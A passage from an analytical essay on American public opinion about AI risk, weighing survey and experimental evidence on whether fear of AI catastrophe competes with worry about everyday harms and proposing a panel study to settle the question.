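Polls can't show whether one kind of worry reduces the other. Critics such as Bender and Hanna argue that talk of all-powerful machines draws attention away from present harms. If they are right, the warnings of 2025 may have increased fear of catastrophe while reducing everyday worries.

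Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in three online experiments. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts differed in subject but not in tone.

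Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. In the third experiment, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. Reading about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one participant in four moving up a full point.

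Worry about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing immediate harm by 0.18 points. A drop appeared only in the second experiment, where people who had read these headlines thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This result fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they had run, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in every group of that experiment, including those who had just read about extinction, rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

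Hoes called concern about extinction "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, so she probably did not want to help the people who warn of it. The essay on complementary worries objects to the phrase but points out that any bias she had would have worked against the finding. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make an individual care less about deepfakes or jobs. They are weaker evidence about newspapers and governments, which have limited space and money. Someone can give two dangers a high rating, but an editor who puts one on the front page has to leave something else out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on funding,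 expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

The experiments also can't show what drove opinion in 2025. They took place a year earlier, used paid online survey takers, and measured opinions right after participants finished reading. They show that warnings can raise fear of catastrophe, but not how many Americans saw such warnings or whether the effect lasted.

### Evidence for a common distrust

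Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey is the best evidence that the two kinds of worry occur together. Between February and April 2025, 2,818 American adults rated their agreement with statements about AI on a scale from −3 to +3. Agreement averaged 1.4 for a statement about ethical problems such as bias and invasions of privacy, 1.2 for one about severe dangers, and −0.3 for one saying that development should speed up.

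People who agreed more with one of the statements about risk also tended to agree more with the others. This included a statement that put ethical problems ahead of speculative dangers, which should have appealed to people who dismiss extinction risk. A habit of agreeing with survey statements doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because the same people tended to disagree with speeding up AI. Advocates often treat ethical problems and extinction risk as competing concerns, but much of the public apparently doesn't.

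Hoes and Gilardi found that answers about existential and immediate risks form two separate clusters. People can distinguish the dangers of AI and still have a general attitude that affects how they rate them all. Similarly, reading and mathematics are separate skills, but children who are good at one tend to be good at the other.

The Pulse survey can't show that this general attitude got worse. The interviews took place before most of the events of 2025, and agreement with the statements had hardly changed since the summer of 2024. The survey also can't show whether one worry caused the other, because it measured the link between them at only one moment.

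Polls on trust in AI provide little evidence that growing distrust drove the rise. Pew asked whether people would ever trust AI to make important decisions for them. The share answering no fell from 63 percent in August 2024 to 54 percent in June 2025, mainly because more people were unsure. In YouGov's polls, the share with little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information rose from 43 percent in March 2025 to 50 percent in June (YouGov 2025), but it was back to 45 percent by April 2026. By then, distrust of AI's ability to make ethical or unbiased decisions was within a percentage point of its March 2025 level.

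Distrust of AI's makers did not clearly grow either. The share of people who were very concerned about technology companies concentrating power rose only 3 points between March 2025 and April 2026, to 46 percent. When Pew asked why AI's risks were high, just 2 percent mentioned general distrust of technology companies.

A feeling of lacking control did grow. Pew found that 61 percent of Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives in June 2025, up from 55 percent ten months earlier. Fear of losing human oversight of decisions was one of the two fastest-growing worries on YouGov's list. This feeling could connect everyday and catastrophic worries, because a person whose job application goes to a chatbot and a person who fears a superintelligence can both have it. The distrust explanation may therefore be more accurate as a claim about control than about trust. But the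 polls don't show whether the people who wanted more control also became more negative about AI.

### A study that could settle the question

Nobody seems to have published a count of 2026 news stories or online searches that separates catastrophic from everyday worries. It would be hard to tell which worry grew from even a careful count, since a person frightened by *AI 2027* might search for its title and never type "extinction".

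A better approach would be a panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly. Researchers could recruit about 3,000 adults at random and ask them every two months about AI's effects on society, several everyday worries, fear of catastrophe, trust, control and political priorities. They would also ask what people had recently read, watched or experienced, including whether AI had affected their work or their children. They would need to randomize the order of the questions so that a question about weapons did not always come before one about extinction.

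They could then compare each person's answers over time:

change in view of AI = a + b × change in everyday worry + c × change in fear of catastrophe + other influences

Here a is the change among people whose worries stayed the same, and b and c measure how closely everyday and catastrophic worries, respectively, are linked to a change of view. A large b and a small c would favor the everyday explanation, and the reverse would favor the catastrophic one. If adding trust and control to the formula moved both b and c towards zero, a common attitude behind both worries would be the more likely cause.

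The order of changes also matters, because people who have already turned against AI may start to worry about everything it does. Suppose 390 of the 3,000 people turn negative, equivalent to YouGov's 13-point rise, and 78 of them (20 percent) had become more afraid of extinction two months earlier. This would be little evidence that fear of extinction was the cause if 20 percent of the people who did not turn negative had also become more afraid. If only 5 percent of that group had, fear of extinction would be a plausible cause.

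Even then, something else could have caused both changes. The researchers could reduce this problem by running an experiment within the panel. They might randomly assign members to three groups and send each a weekly selection of real news for three months. One group would receive stories about AI's catastrophic risks, another about its effects on jobs, children and bills, and the third about subjects unrelated to AI. Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's participants, these people would read the news over a realistic period, and later interviews would show whether any effect lasted.

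A new survey can't reliably establish what people thought in December 2024, because people remember their past opinions poorly. But Pew may already have useful data. It draws its samples from a standing panel and asked about concern and excitement in both August 2024 and June 2025, so some of the same people probably answered both times. Pew could identify those who had become more concerned than excited and read the reasons they gave in June. The national figure hardly changed between the two surveys, but individuals may have shifted in both directions.

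The Annenberg Public Policy Center put the same core questions about AI to roughly 1,300 American adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Because it uses a standing panel, it could link the answers of anyone who took part in both surveys. Those linked answers would come too late to explain the 2025 rise in concern, but they would provide a baseline from just before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.
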